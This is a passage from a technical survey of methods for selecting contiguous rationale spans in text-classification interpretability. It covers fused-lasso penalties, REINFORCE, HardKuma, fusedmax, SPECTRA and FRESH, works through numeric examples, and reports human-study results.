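Lei and colleagues sum the penalties, so each selected word adds the same amount in a long review as in a short one. Others average them. *Single-Pass, Depth-Selective Reading for Multi-Aspect Sentiment Analysis* divides its sparsity penalty by the number of tokens. In *SemViQA*, a system that checks factual claims in Vietnamese, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) divide the sparsity penalty by the number of tokens, T, and the contiguity penalty by the number of neighbouring pairs, T − 1.

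Averaging the penalties changes the threshold for keeping an isolated word in a text of n words to λ₁/n + 2λ₂/(n − 1). This threshold is about a tenth as high in a 300-word text as in a 30-word one, so an isolated word that is too weak to be kept in a short review may be kept in a long one. Summing the penalties can instead be too strict on long texts. Keeping 20% of the words incurs ten times the penalty in the 300-word text, but the evidence in those words is unlikely to improve the prediction ten times as much, since much of it will be redundant.

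*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) mainly penalizes the square of the mask's average value, so the penalty for adding a word grows with the share of the text already kept. With its settings for the correct class, adding a word raises the penalty about five times as much when the mask keeps half the text as when it keeps a tenth.

Averaging both penalties hardly affects the gap rule, because n and n − 1 nearly cancel, but averaging only one changes it greatly. Dabkowski and Gal's image objective averages the mask's area but sums the differences between neighbours. Applied to text, it would fill a gap whenever gλ₁/n < 2λ₂. With λ₂ = 2λ₁, this becomes g < 4n, so every gap would be filled. Published weights are therefore comparable only between methods that normalise in the same way.

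The penalty also needs a rule for the edges of the text, because the first word has no predecessor. Lei and colleagues write their sum without a range, so they don't specify what to compare the first word with. The fused lasso sums only over pairs of actual neighbours, so a span adds no penalty where it touches the start or end of the text. A programmer could instead place an imaginary dropped word before the text, or one at each end, which would add a penalty wherever a span touches a padded edge.

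In the twelve-word example with λ₁ = 0.4 and λ₂ = 2, the convention alone decides the result:

| Convention | Best mask | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Both edges free | All twelve words | 1.0 |
| Charge at the start only | Words 4 to 12 | 0.2 |
| Charge at both edges | None | 0 |

If the penalty doesn't count a boundary at the start or end of a text, it favours spans that touch either end, where film reviewers, for example, often put their verdict. Counting boundaries at both ends treats all positions alike and gives the whole text the same boundary penalty as any other span. The difference matters most in short texts and under strong penalties.

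A similar problem arises when a program processes texts in batches and pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. If the penalty includes the pair made up of the last real token and the first filler token, it mistakenly penalizes any difference between their mask values. Tran and colleagues avoid this by counting a pair only if both tokens are real.

### Absolute and squared differences on soft masks

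On a hard mask it makes no difference whether the penalty uses absolute or squared differences, because 0 and 1 are their own squares. On a soft mask the choice affects the shape of the result. Here are two ways for a mask to rise from 0 to 1, with the total charge under three versions of the penalty:

| Mask values | Absolute | Squared | Cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
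| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The absolute penalty is the same for a sudden jump as for a gradual rise of the same height, so the prediction loss and the sparsity penalty determine where the edge goes and how sharp it is. With the squared penalty, splitting the jump into k equal steps divides the penalty by k, so a five-step rise has one fifth the penalty of a single jump. The squared penalty therefore favors masks that fade in and out of a phrase.

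A difference of 0.05 between neighbours adds 0.05 to the absolute penalty but only 0.0025 to the squared one. The squared penalty weakens as neighbours approach each other, so it usually leaves them slightly unequal. The absolute penalty can make them exactly equal because it pushes just as hard however small the difference. *A Regularized Framework for Sparse and Structured Neural Attention* (Niculae and Blondel, 2017) uses this property in fusedmax, a way of computing a network's attention weights. Fusedmax produces runs of neighbouring words with exactly equal weight, and most other words can get a weight of exactly zero. Attention weights have to sum to 1, so the selection can't be empty, and an extremely strong penalty would spread the weight evenly over the whole text.

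A total variation penalty can keep an edge sharp while reducing its contrast. Chambolle and colleagues work out a simple case in which the target signal is 0 on the left half of a line and 1 on the right half. The best signal minimises the squared distance to this target plus λ times the total variation. For λ below 0.5, it is λ on the left and 1 − λ on the right, so λ = 0.1 gives values of 0.1 and 0.9. The jump stays sharp and in the same place, but its height shrinks to 1 − 2λ. When λ is 0.5 or more, the best signal is 0.5 everywhere.

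Shimamura and colleagues criticise the fused lasso for the same effect. The penalty is large where neighbouring weights belong to different groups, so it can understate real differences between the groups and make predictions less accurate. In a soft mask, the weights of a phrase and its surroundings would become more alike in the same way. Hard masks avoid this because they have no intermediate values, but a strong penalty makes them drop or absorb whole pieces.

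The name "total variation" is used for several different penalties. Dabkowski and Gal use it for a sum of squared differences. Fong and Vedaldi raise the differences between pixels to a power, which they set to 3. One would expect such powers to produce the blurry masks that Dabkowski and Gal complained of in searches on a single image, although Fong and Vedaldi also enlarge a coarse mask, which would blur the result too. On text, Tran and colleagues square the differences between neighbouring tokens' probabilities of belonging to the evidence. That penalty encourages smooth probabilities more than clear phrase boundaries, so a later cut-off has to set the boundaries.

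Absolute differences have another advantage, which is that the total variation of any soft mask equals its average number of span boundaries over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. For example, the soft mask 0, 1, 0.4, 1, 0 has a total variation of 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 1 = 3.2. A cut-off below 0.4 gives one span with two boundaries, and a cut-off above 0.4 gives two spans with four boundaries in total, so the average is 0.4 · 2 + 0.6 · 4 = 3.2. The number of kept words averages in the same way, and so does the kept value if word values add up. In that case, the objective being minimized has a value for the soft mask that is the average of its values for the hard masks, so at least one hard mask does as well as the soft mask or better.

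Chambolle and colleagues use this argument to prove that, with additive values and absolute differences, thresholding an optimal soft mask at any level gives an optimal hard mask. The best soft mask therefore scores no better than the best hard mask. The guarantee fails for squared differences. It also fails for most neural networks, because their loss on a half-kept word need not be halfway between the loss with the word kept and the loss with it dropped.

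### What a stronger penalty must cost

If the search finds the exact optimum each time, raising λ₂ never improves the rest of the objective. This holds for any word values and any network.

Write A(z) for the prediction loss of mask z plus its sparsity charge, and B(z) for its number of boundaries. Let z be the best mask at strength λ₂, and let z′ be the best mask at a higher strength λ₂′. Each is at least as good as the other at its own strength:

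A(z) + λ₂B(z) ≤ A(z′) + λ₂B(z′)

A(z′) + λ₂′B(z′) ≤ A(z) + λ₂′B(z)

Adding the two lines cancels the A terms and leaves

(λ₂′ − λ₂) · (B(z′) − B(z)) ≤ 0

Since λ₂′ is larger than λ₂, the new mask cannot have more boundaries than the old one. Rearranging the first line then gives

A(z) − A(z′) ≤ λ₂ · (B(z′) − B(z)) ≤ 0

so A(z′) is at least as large as A(z). This is an exchange argument, because it swaps each optimum into the other's problem. Chambolle and colleagues use the same device to show that the regions they get from different thresholds nest inside each other.

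The twelve-word example with λ₁ = 0.5 shows the whole progression. Here the prediction loss is the value of the dropped words:

| λ₂ | Words kept | Boundaries | Prediction loss | Loss plus sparsity charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.15 | 4, 7 and 11 | 6 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.15 to 0.5 | 4 and 7 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 4 to 7 | 2 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| Above 1.5 | None | 0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The argument applies to the prediction loss and the sparsity penalty together, so the prediction loss alone can still fall. At λ₁ = 0.4, raising λ₂ from 1 to 2 switches the best mask from words 4 to 7 to the whole text. The loss drops from 0.8 to 0 because the mask now includes word 11, but the sparsity penalty triples from 1.6 to 4.8. An experimenter who saw only the loss might conclude that contiguity had improved the rationale, when the loss fell because the mask kept more text. If the number of kept words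 is fixed, the sparsity penalty is constant and raising λ₂ cannot lower the prediction loss. Comparisons between penalised and unpenalised rationales are therefore most informative at equal length.

The argument applies both to a post-hoc search on a single text and to a select-then-predict model. For the model, A and B are averages over the training set, and the optimum is over the parameters of both networks. The argument does not extend to accuracy on new texts. A selector that can pick any combination of words may overfit its training data, so a penalty that rules out many of those combinations could raise or lower accuracy on new texts.

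It also does not cover searches that stop short of the optimum, as they usually do with neural networks. Noisy training may settle on a poor solution, and a contiguity penalty may lead the search to a different mask with a lower loss than the unpenalised search found. Lei and colleagues included λ₂ = 0 in their AskUbuntu runs, but they report the results by the share of text kept rather than by λ₂, so the results do not show which way the effect went.

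### A penalty without grammar

The contiguity penalty depends only on the positions of the kept words, so a break between "very" and "pleasant" adds as much to it as a break between two paragraphs.

In the beer review from the opening example, one sentence ends with "i thought it was delicious" and the next begins with "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Suppose that a model predicting the overall rating finds only "delicious" and "pleasant" useful, and both are valuable enough to keep. Three tokens separate them: the full stop, "a" and "very". With Lei and colleagues' ratio, the penalty fills a gap of three, so the rationale becomes "delicious. a very pleasant". This single span crosses a sentence boundary, joins a remark about taste to one about colour, and stops before the noun that "pleasant" describes.

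The penalty also does not complete phrases. The rule for extending a span does not involve λ₂, so a span in the middle of a text ends at a word that is worth at least its sparsity penalty, and articles or nouns beyond that word stay out unless they have enough value of their own. In the earlier example with invented values, a sparsity penalty of 0.02 per word kept only "pleasant" and "color", which was worth 0.03, and dropped the words between them, worth at most 0.01 each. Extending a span from "pleasant" to "color" would add three words, with a total sparsity penalty of 0.06 and a value of at most 0.05, so the extension never improves the mask. Once λ₂ exceeds 0.005, the best mask drops "color" and keeps only "pleasant". No value of λ₂ produces the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the rationale.

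The fused lasso also makes no special provision for related words that are far apart, such as a "not" seven words before its adjective. Depending on the strength of the two penalty terms and the values of the words, it selects the words in between, drops one of the pieces, or keeps both as separate spans and incurs the extra penalty. Niculae and Blondel acknowledge that contiguity may be too strict an assumption and offer an alternative, oscarmax, which encourages groups of words to share the same attention weight wherever they appear. It can group "not" and "pleasant" without highlighting the words between them, but it gives up the unbroken phrase that the fused lasso was meant to provide.

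## Training with the penalty, and other ways to obtain spans

The calculations so far assume that the search finds the best mask. In a select-then-predict model, a neural network has to learn, by following gradients, to produce good masks for texts it has never seen. The contiguity penalty is simplest on a hard mask, where it counts boundaries, but a hard mask has no useful gradient. Some researchers get around this by sampling masks at random or by using masks that are only partly hard. Others drop the penalty and build contiguity into the rule that selects the words.

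### Why a hard mask blocks the gradient

Training adjusts each parameter of a network according to how a tiny change in it would affect the loss. Suppose a selector keeps every word with a probability above 0.5 and gives "pleasant" a probability of 0.62. A tiny change in the parameters may move this to 0.63, but the word stays in the rationale and the predictor receives the same text, so the loss does not change and the gradient is 0. The loss changes only when the probability crosses 0.5, and then it jumps. The penalties behave the same way, because the number of boundaries in a hard mask is a whole number and cannot change by a tiny amount.

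Each randomly drawn mask value is still 0 or 1, but the average loss over all the masks the selector might draw changes smoothly with the selector's probabilities. If the probability of selecting "pleasant" rises from 62% to 63%, the masks that contain it count slightly more in the average. Lei and colleagues therefore minimise this expected loss, which includes both the prediction loss and the two penalties. Computing it exactly would require running the predictor on every possible mask, and a 145-word beer review has about 4 × 10⁴³ of them.

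### Sampling masks and weighting them by cost

Lei and colleagues estimate the gradient from a few sampled masks with REINFORCE, a 1992 method from reinforcement learning. It uses the fact that the gradient of a probability p(z) equals p(z) times the gradient of log p(z). Hence

gradient of E[cost(z)] = E[cost(z) · gradient of log p(z)]

where E is the average over masks z drawn from the selector. For each review, the selector draws a few masks and the predictor reads the text that each one keeps. The program adds up the cost of each mask and changes the selector's parameters to make expensive masks less likely relative to cheap ones. The predictor learns in the ordinary way from the same samples.

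This method doesn't need a gradient for the contiguity penalty. The program only counts the boundaries in a finished mask and adds λ₂ for each. Lei and colleagues remark that assessing a finished rationale is easier than directly guiding how the selector makes it.

The disadvantage is noise, which is visible even with a single word. Suppose that the selector turns a score into a selection probability p with a sigmoid. The gradient of log p(z) with respect to that score is then z − p. Let p be 0.5, and let the cost be 0.3 if the selector keeps the word and 0.5 if it drops it:

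| Draw | Cost | z − p | Estimated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Drop | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The two estimates average −0.05, which correctly raises the score, since keeping the word gives a lower loss. But half of the draws produce an estimate with the wrong sign and three times the magnitude of the true gradient.

In a full review, the estimate for each word uses the loss for the whole mask. If a sample keeps "delicious" but also ten stray words elsewhere, the penalty for their boundaries counts against "delicious" too. Separating one word's effect from the others' takes many samples.

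A common remedy is to subtract a baseline from the cost. In the example, subtracting 0.4 gives an estimate of −0.05 for both draws, which removes the noise. No single baseline works this well when there are many words. Lei and colleagues mention such variance reduction only as a possible improvement. In *SPECTRA*, Guerreiro and Martins (2021) used a running average of past costs as the baseline. With top-k selection at test time, the average F1 score rose from 0.76 to 0.78 on SST, a set of single sentences labelled for sentiment, but fell from 0.66 to 0.56 on hotel reviews.

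### How training collapses

The contiguity penalty is most disruptive early in training. If an untrained selector gives each of 145 words a probability of 0.5 and draws them independently, half of the 144 neighbouring pairs will differ on average, giving 72 boundaries. At Lei and colleagues' settings for λ₂, these add 0.029 to 0.058 to the training objective, three to six times the typical error of a model that reads the full text. The selector can remove this penalty without learning anything about beer, by moving all the probabilities towards 0 or all of them towards 1. The sparsity penalty favours 0, and only the noisy signal from the prediction loss works against it.

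Lei and colleagues' models got past this stage. In the first epochs they mostly selected words from sentences about the wrong aspect, but after a few more epochs precision became high. One selector decided on each word separately, and another took its earlier decisions into account. The second learned faster, but their final precision was similar, with 94.8% of the first selector's words and 96.3% of the second's in sentences about the beer's appearance.

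Others had more trouble training with the penalty. Jain and colleagues tried 20 combinations of λ₁ and λ₂ for their version of this model, and in many cases it selected the entire text or nothing at all. Even with the best combination, the F1 score on SST ranged from 0.49 to 0.83 across five random seeds when they forced the rationale to be one span. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* reports that strengthening a total variation penalty quickly led to rationales with all of the words or none, and attributes this to strong regularisation overpowering the weak signal from REINFORCE.

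Noise is probably only part of the explanation. In the twelve-word example of the previous section, which involved no sampling, a strong penalty made the optimal mask either empty or full. A better gradient estimate would help a selector at moderate values of λ₂, but at high values the selector would more reliably arrive at an empty or full mask, which is useless as an explanation.

### HardKuma

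In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) replaced the coin flip for each word with a random number that is often exactly 0 or exactly 1 but can also fall in between. They built its distribution, HardKuma, from the Kumaraswamy distribution, which covers the numbers between 0 and 1. The Kumaraswamy distribution has two positive shape parameters, a and b, which determine whether its values cluster near 0, near 1, at both ends or in the middle.

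The selector outputs a and b for each word. The program then makes the mask value h in four steps:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Convert it to a Kumaraswamy value, k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a).
3. Stretch the range, for example to between −0.1 and 1.1, with t = −0.1 + 1.2k.
4. Clip the result: h is 0 if t is negative, 1 if t is above 1, and t otherwise.

With a = b = 0.5, for example, a draw of u = 0.1 gives k = 0.036 and t = −0.057, so the mask value is exactly 0. A draw of 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.575, and a draw of 0.9 gives exactly 1. At these settings, the word gets a 0 about 16% of the time, a 1 about 21% of the time, and a value in between about 64% of the time.

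The randomness now comes from u, which does not depend on the network. Once u is drawn, the mask value is an ordinary function of a and b, so the gradient of the prediction loss can pass through it to the selector without REINFORCE. This works only when the mask value falls strictly between 0 and 1. If the value has been clipped to 0 or 1, a small change in a or b does not alter it, so no gradient from the prediction loss reaches the selector through that word's mask value on that draw.

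The penalties do not depend on the draws at all, because Bastings and colleagues compute their expected values with a formula. Write qᵢ for the probability that word i gets exactly 0, which for the stretched range above is

qᵢ = 1 − (1 − (1/12)^a)^b

The expected number of kept words is the sum of 1 − qᵢ. If the draws are independent, the expected number of transitions between zero and nonzero values is

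Σ [qᵢ(1 − qᵢ₊₁) + (1 − qᵢ)qᵢ₊₁]

The first product is the chance that the mask drops word i and keeps the next one, and the second is the chance of the reverse. Both formulas are smooth in a and b, so the gradient of the contiguity penalty can be computed exactly, whereas Lei and colleagues had to count boundaries in samples. If the selector takes earlier decisions into account, the draws are no longer independent, and the penalties have to be estimated along a sampled sequence.

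### Aiming at a chosen level

Penalty weights are hard to choose because nobody knows in advance how much text a given λ₁ will select. Bastings and colleagues set a target instead and let training find the weight. With R for the expected share of words kept and r for the target, they solve

max over λ, min over the networks: prediction loss + λ(R − r)

Here λ is a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that training adjusts. If the selector keeps 20% of the words and the target is 13%, R − r is positive and training raises λ, which increases the penalty for keeping words. If the share falls below the target, training lowers λ. The target applies to the average over many texts, so a single review can have a longer or shorter rationale.

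The same formula allows a second target for the number of transitions. A researcher could set a target of six transitions per review, or about three spans, without guessing a λ₂ that produces them. But in their beer review experiments, Bastings and colleagues set a target only for the share of words and gave the transition term a fixed weight between 0.0001 and 0.0004. They describe no transition term for their other two tasks, sentiment classification and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

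The HardKuma paper also reports no run on the beer reviews without the contiguity penalty, so its experiments don't show what the penalty contributed. It compares HardKuma with its own version of Lei and colleagues' model, with both selecting the same share of words. HardKuma's selected words came from the right sentences more often, 98.1% against 94.8% for appearance and 89.8% against 80.5% for palate. Both models had a contiguity penalty, so having one cannot by itself explain the difference.

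When Bastings and colleagues used self-adjusting penalty weights with ordinary coin-flip masks, training was unstable and the model sometimes selected every word. Guerreiro and Martins found that HardKuma, too, needed careful tuning on each dataset, although less than the REINFORCE models. Across five random seeds on beer reviews, the average share of words it kept ranged from 0 to 17%. They also had to train it for the full number of epochs, because stopping early often favoured models that selected almost all of the text.

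### The grey-mask loophole

The penalty can also be applied to the selection probabilities themselves, as Σ |pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁|. This version has a gradient and needs no sampling, but despite its similar form it measures a different quantity from the penalty on sampled masks.

Take two neighbouring words, each with a probability of 0.5. Independent draws give four equally likely masks:

| Mask | Transitions |
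|---|---|
| 0 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 | 0 |

The expected number of transitions is 0.5, but the penalty on the probabilities is |0.5 − 0.5| = 0. For a 145-word review with every probability at 0.5, the expected number is 72, and that penalty is still 0.

The previous section showed that the total variation of a soft mask equals its average number of boundaries over all cut-offs, if the same cut-off applies to every word. Independent draws in effect give each word its own cut-off, so when two words have equal probabilities, often one is selected and the other is not.

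A soft mask can lower the penalty without hiding any words if the program multiplies each word's vector by its mask value and never samples. A mask value of 0.5 everywhere incurs no contiguity penalty and half the sparsity penalty of keeping the full text. The predictor receives every word's vector halved, but since it trains together with the selector, it can learn to scale the vectors back up and use the whole review.

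The problem appears when someone turns the mask into a rationale. Suppose four neighbouring words have values of 0.500, 0.503, 0.499 and 0.502. Their total variation is only 0.010, so the mask incurs almost no penalty. Yet top-k selection with k = 2 keeps the second and fourth words, which aren't adjacent. Using a cut-off instead, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 would reduce the rationale from all four words to none.

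HardKuma's penalties largely close this loophole, because they count any word with a nonzero value as fully kept. A uniformly grey mask has no transitions, but its expected share of kept words is 100%, well above any useful target. A smaller loophole remains. The values 1, 0.1 and 1 contain no transition between zero and nonzero, but a reader who sees only the strong words sees two fragments.

### Smoothing inside the attention layer

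Another group of methods avoids sampling by making the selection itself a small optimisation problem with a smooth answer. Niculae and Blondel's fusedmax does this for attention weights, which have to be at least 0 and sum to 1. Given a score sᵢ for each word, fusedmax finds the weights that minimise

½ Σ (weightᵢ − sᵢ)² + λ Σ |weightᵢ − weightᵢ₋₁|

Suppose five words have scores of 0, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 and 0. Without the second term, the best weights are 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0, which select two separate words. With λ = 0.2, they are 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ and 0, so the middle word joins its neighbours in one span. The weights change gradually with the scores, so training can use an exact gradient.

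The smoothing happens inside the layer, so the network learns scores that work well after smoothing, but nothing sets the length of the rationale. Guerreiro and Martins used fusedmax to select rationales and found that, over five random seeds, their average length ranged from 14% to 100% of the text on SST and from 3% to 98% on beer reviews. With sparsemax, the same method without the contiguity term, the average length on beer reviews stayed between 9% and 13%. Guerreiro and Martins explain that fusedmax gives neighbouring words equal weight, so the rationale can spread over the whole text when the scores are similar. This is another version of the collapse into a full mask, and sampling noise cannot be the cause here.

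### SPECTRA

Guerreiro and Martins designed SPECTRA to control both length and contiguity. The selector gives each word a score sᵢ, and the program looks for the mask that maximises

Σ sᵢzᵢ + r Σ zᵢzᵢ₊₁

without keeping more than a set share of the words. The second sum counts the neighbouring pairs in which the mask keeps both words, and each pair earns a reward r.

SPECTRA's reward for adjacent pairs of kept words is closely related to the fused lasso. A mask that keeps K words in S spans has K − S such pairs. If K is fixed, each additional span reduces the total reward by r, just as it would add 2λ₂ to the fused lasso penalty. But if K can change, adding a useless word to the end of a span earns another r, whereas λ₂ gives no incentive to extend the span. The reward therefore favours longer rationales as well as fewer spans, though the limit on length restricts how long they can get.

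For example, suppose four words have scores of 0.6, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.45, and the mask can include two of them. Without a reward, the best choice is the first and third words, which total 1.1 and leave the mask in two pieces. The adjacent third and fourth words total 0.95, so they become the best choice only if the reward r is above 0.15.

The Viterbi algorithm finds the best mask without trying them all. It moves through the text from left to right. At each word, for every possible number of words kept so far, it stores the best score if the current word is kept and the best score if it is dropped. For a 145-word review with a limit of 14 kept words, it stores roughly 4,000 scores.

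An exact best mask would again consist of zeros and ones, which would block the gradient. During training, SPECTRA therefore subtracts ½ Σ zᵢ² from the objective and allows values between 0 and 1. For a single word with a score of 0.3, the best value is 0.3, and it rises to 0.31 if the score does. At test time, SPECTRA scales the scores so that almost all the values become 0 or 1.

Training was much steadier with SPECTRA than with sampling. On hotel reviews, SPECTRA's F1 scores stayed between 0.90 and 0.92 over five random seeds, while the REINFORCE model with a baseline ranged from 0.34 to 0.64 under top-k selection. However, SPECTRA was slower on long texts, taking 600 seconds per epoch on the IMDB film reviews, compared with 120 for REINFORCE or HardKuma.

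The reward's effect on contiguity is less clear. Guerreiro and Martins set r to only 0.001 or 0.005 and report no run with r = 0. They note that SPECTRA's rationales for beer reviews usually leave out stopwords (very common words such as "the" and "of"), so the rationales still contain many of the gaps that a contiguity term should fill. One reason may be that the reward is part of the selection rule and not of the training loss. The selector learns its own scores, so it can outweigh a fixed reward by increasing the differences between them. It cannot outweigh the λ₂ penalty this way, because that penalty is added to the loss whatever the scores are.

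### The best single span

In FRESH, Jain and colleagues score words with one classifier and train a second on the selected words. The scores come from either the first classifier's gradients or its second-to-last layer's attention to each word. A fixed rule turns the scores into a hard mask before the second classifier starts to train, so no gradient has to pass through the selection.

For contiguous rationales, the rule adds up the scores in every run of k words and keeps the run with the highest total. For non-contiguous rationales, it keeps the k highest-scoring words (top-k selection). Jain and colleagues set k to the average length of the human rationales in the dataset, rounded to the nearest 10% of the text. If a dataset had no human rationales, they set k to 20% of the text. On Movies, k was 30%, so the contiguous rationale for a typical review was a single block of more than 200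 words.

Unlike the fused lasso, the rule guarantees a single span, but it can never select two. If the strongest evidence is two phrases at opposite ends of a review, the span can contain only one of them, and the rest of its k words are whatever is nearby. The rule also has to select all k words when a short phrase would be enough.

Jain and colleagues tested a more flexible version in which all the texts in a dataset share an allowance of words. Every text starts with a span of minimum length, and the program repeatedly gives one more word to the text whose span would gain the most importance. In their figures, flexible spans lowered F1 relative to fixed lengths by about 0.02 on Movies and by 0.026 or 0.043, depending on the source of the importance scores, on AGNews, a set of short news articles. They nevertheless describe the two methods' results as about the same. One likely reason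 for the drop is that importance scores from different texts are not comparable, so some texts receive too few words.

FRESH can also train a separate network to imitate the selected spans, which allows human highlights to be added to the training data. This network classifies each word independently, so its output can contain gaps even if every training example was one span. Jain and colleagues suggest linking the classifications of neighbouring words as future work.

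The contiguous and top-k versions of FRESH use the same scores and select the same number of words, so differences between their results come from the shape of the selection. The published HardKuma and SPECTRA experiments change several things at once, so they don't isolate the effect of shape.

### Sentences and paragraphs as units

A mask can also have one value per sentence or paragraph instead of one per word, which keeps the words in each unit together without a penalty. Brinner and Zarrieß cite 2021 work by Chalkidis and colleagues that selects whole paragraphs from European Court of Human Rights cases.

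Larger units make the search far easier. A review with ten sentences has only 1,024 possible sentence masks, so a program could compute the expected cost exactly by running the predictor 1,024 times. Sentence masks also follow grammatical boundaries, which the fused lasso ignores. In the earlier example about the handsome bottle, a sentence mask keeps "not" together with "pleasant".

But a sentence mask also keeps "handsome", so a reader can't tell which words in the sentence mattered. If a reviewer praises the colour and criticises the smell in one sentence, the mask cannot separate the praise from the criticism. Overlap scores can hide this weakness because the human labels for beer and hotel reviews cover whole sentences, which favours a method that selects whole sentences over one that picks the decisive phrase.

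Sentence units also suit large language models, for example when a model answers a question from a long document. The quantity to explain is then the probability the model assigns to its own answer, rather than the probability of a class. The simplest test deletes one sentence at a time and measures how far this probability falls, which takes 40 extra runs for a document of 40 sentences. If two sentences state the same fact, this test misses both, because deleting either one leaves the answer as likely as before. Testing every combination of sentences would find such pairs but would take about 10¹² runs, so a practical method has to sample combinations or search for a good mask, as it would with words.

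### Letting each word influence its neighbours

Brinner and Zarrieß obtain spans by changing what the search can adjust. Their method dates from July 2023, when Brinner and Zarrieß first published it at a computational linguistics conference, two years before they posted the paper again in 2025. The search does not set the mask values directly. Each word i has a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ, and the word's influence on the word at position j is

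wᵢ · exp(−(i − j)² / σᵢ)

The mask value of word j is the sigmoid of the total influence on it from all words, including itself. A large positive weight therefore raises the mask values of neighbouring words too, and the width determines how far this effect extends.

Suppose that one word has a weight of 4 and all the others have a weight of −1 with a width so small that they affect only themselves. The mask values around the strong word are then:

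| Distance from the strong word | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Width 4 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.36 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the narrow setting selects three words and the wide one selects five. One important word is enough to produce a phrase, even if the words around it help the model little.

To encourage wide influence, the search subtracts a multiple of the average of log σᵢ from its objective. Because of the logarithm, widening from 1 to 2 lowers the objective by the same amount as widening from 10 to 20, so the incentive to widen weakens as the widths grow. Sharp edges remain possible where the model's predictions support them, since a word just outside a phrase can have a strongly negative weight. Brinner and Zarrieß contrast this with Fong and Vedaldi's enlarged coarse masks for images, which are blurred even where a sharp edge would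 be better. For images, however, they also add a penalty on squared differences between neighbouring mask values, because the search has many more values to adjust.

Unlike the fused lasso, this method has no per-span penalty. Two wide phrases far apart incur no more of the width penalty than one, so that penalty does not favor dropping the second phrase or filling the gap between them. Like the fused lasso, the method ignores grammar, because influence depends only on distance, even across sentence boundaries.

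The masks are soft, so their values could settle between 0 and 1. On texts, Brinner and Zarrieß add random noise to the masked input and set some mask values to 0 or 1 at random in every step of the search. They do this to regularise the search, but it should also make partially masked words less useful to the model.

Searching for a separate mask for every text is slow. In *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, Brinner and Zarrieß train the classifier to output a weight and a width for each word and each class, in the same pass as its prediction. They train these outputs by feeding the masked text and its complement back into the classifier, which should predict the correct label from the masked text but not from the complement. The classifier learns its task from the full text, so the masks don't restrict what it can use. This keeps the loss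 of accuracy small, but unlike the rationales of a select-then-predict model, these are not faithful by construction.

The methods leave different choices to the researcher and to training:

| Method | Fixed in advance | Learned or searched for | Can it select several spans? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled hard masks with the fused lasso | Both penalty weights | A selection probability for each word | Yes, with a charge for each |
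| HardKuma on beer reviews | Target share of words, weight of the transition term | Two shape parameters for each word, and the charge for keeping words | Yes, with a charge for each |
| Fusedmax | Strength of the smoothing | A score for each word | Yes, but the total length is uncontrolled |
| SPECTRA | Reward for adjacent words, maximum length | A score for each word | Yes, within the maximum length |
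| FRESH with contiguous rationales | Length, and the limit of one span | Importance scores from a separate classifier | No |
| Sentence or paragraph masks | Boundaries of the units | Which units to keep | Yes |
| Brinner and Zarrieß's masks | Strength of the sparsity and width terms | A weight and a width for each word | Yes, without a charge for each |

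## Whether contiguous rationales help people

A person can find a rationale easy to read, and can guess the right label from it, without learning anything about the model. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), a study of explanations for image classifiers, participants saw an explanation and picked a bird species. The researchers counted separately how often the pick matched the true species and how often it matched the model's prediction. When the model is wrong, no pick can match both. A study that scores answers only against the true label, or uses only texts that the model classified correctly, therefore can't separate understanding the text from understanding the model.

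Most of the direct evidence on contiguity is about reading and guessing labels, and much less is about whether contiguity helps people understand a model.

### Contiguous and scattered text in the FRESH study

Jain and colleagues made the most direct comparison in 2020, when they introduced FRESH. They drew 100 test items each from Movies and MultiRC. For each item, they prepared the human highlights, plus a contiguous and a scattered rationale from each of three sources: random selection, Lei and colleagues' model, and FRESH. The random and machine rationales kept 30% of the text on Movies and 20% on MultiRC.

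Three crowdworkers read each rationale without the rest of the text. They chose a label and rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and the rationale's readability from 1 to 5. The researchers scored the majority label against the true label and averaged the ratings. Each cell in the table gives the result for the scattered version first, then the contiguous version.

| Task | Source | Readability | Confidence | Accuracy |
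|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | Random | 2.07 / 3.80 | 2.09 / 3.18 | 0.65 / 0.84 |
| Movies | Lei and colleagues' model | 2.90 / 4.17 | 2.97 / 3.39 | 0.84 / 0.88 |
| Movies | FRESH | 3.63 / 3.88 | 3.23 / 3.31 | 0.87 / 0.92 |
| Movies | Human highlights | 3.82 | 3.44 | 0.99 |
| MultiRC | Random | 2.39 / 3.49 | 2.56 / 2.85 | 0.58 / 0.65 |
| MultiRC | Lei and colleagues' model | 2.19 / 3.63 | 2.45 / 2.90 | 0.66 / 0.57 |
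| MultiRC | FRESH | 2.50 / 3.68 | 2.60 / 2.78 | 0.65 / 0.69 |
| MultiRC | Human highlights | 4.16 | 3.50 | 0.87 |

Contiguity raised readability in all six pairs, and by more than a point in five. The exception is FRESH on Movies, where readability rose only from 3.63 to 3.88. FRESH's highest-scoring words probably cluster, so its "scattered" rationales may already have contained many phrases. Random scattering produces much worse text, because if each word has a 30% chance of being kept, the average unbroken run is only 1.4 words long.

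The random rationales also show that a high readability rating mostly means the text is unbroken, and isn't evidence that the method found the right words. On Movies, people found random blocks and human highlights about equally easy to read (3.80 and 3.82), but they labelled 99 of the 100 reviews correctly from the human highlights and only 84 from the random blocks. Lei and colleagues' contiguous rationales scored 4.17, well above the human highlights, but readers labelled only 88 reviews correctly from them.

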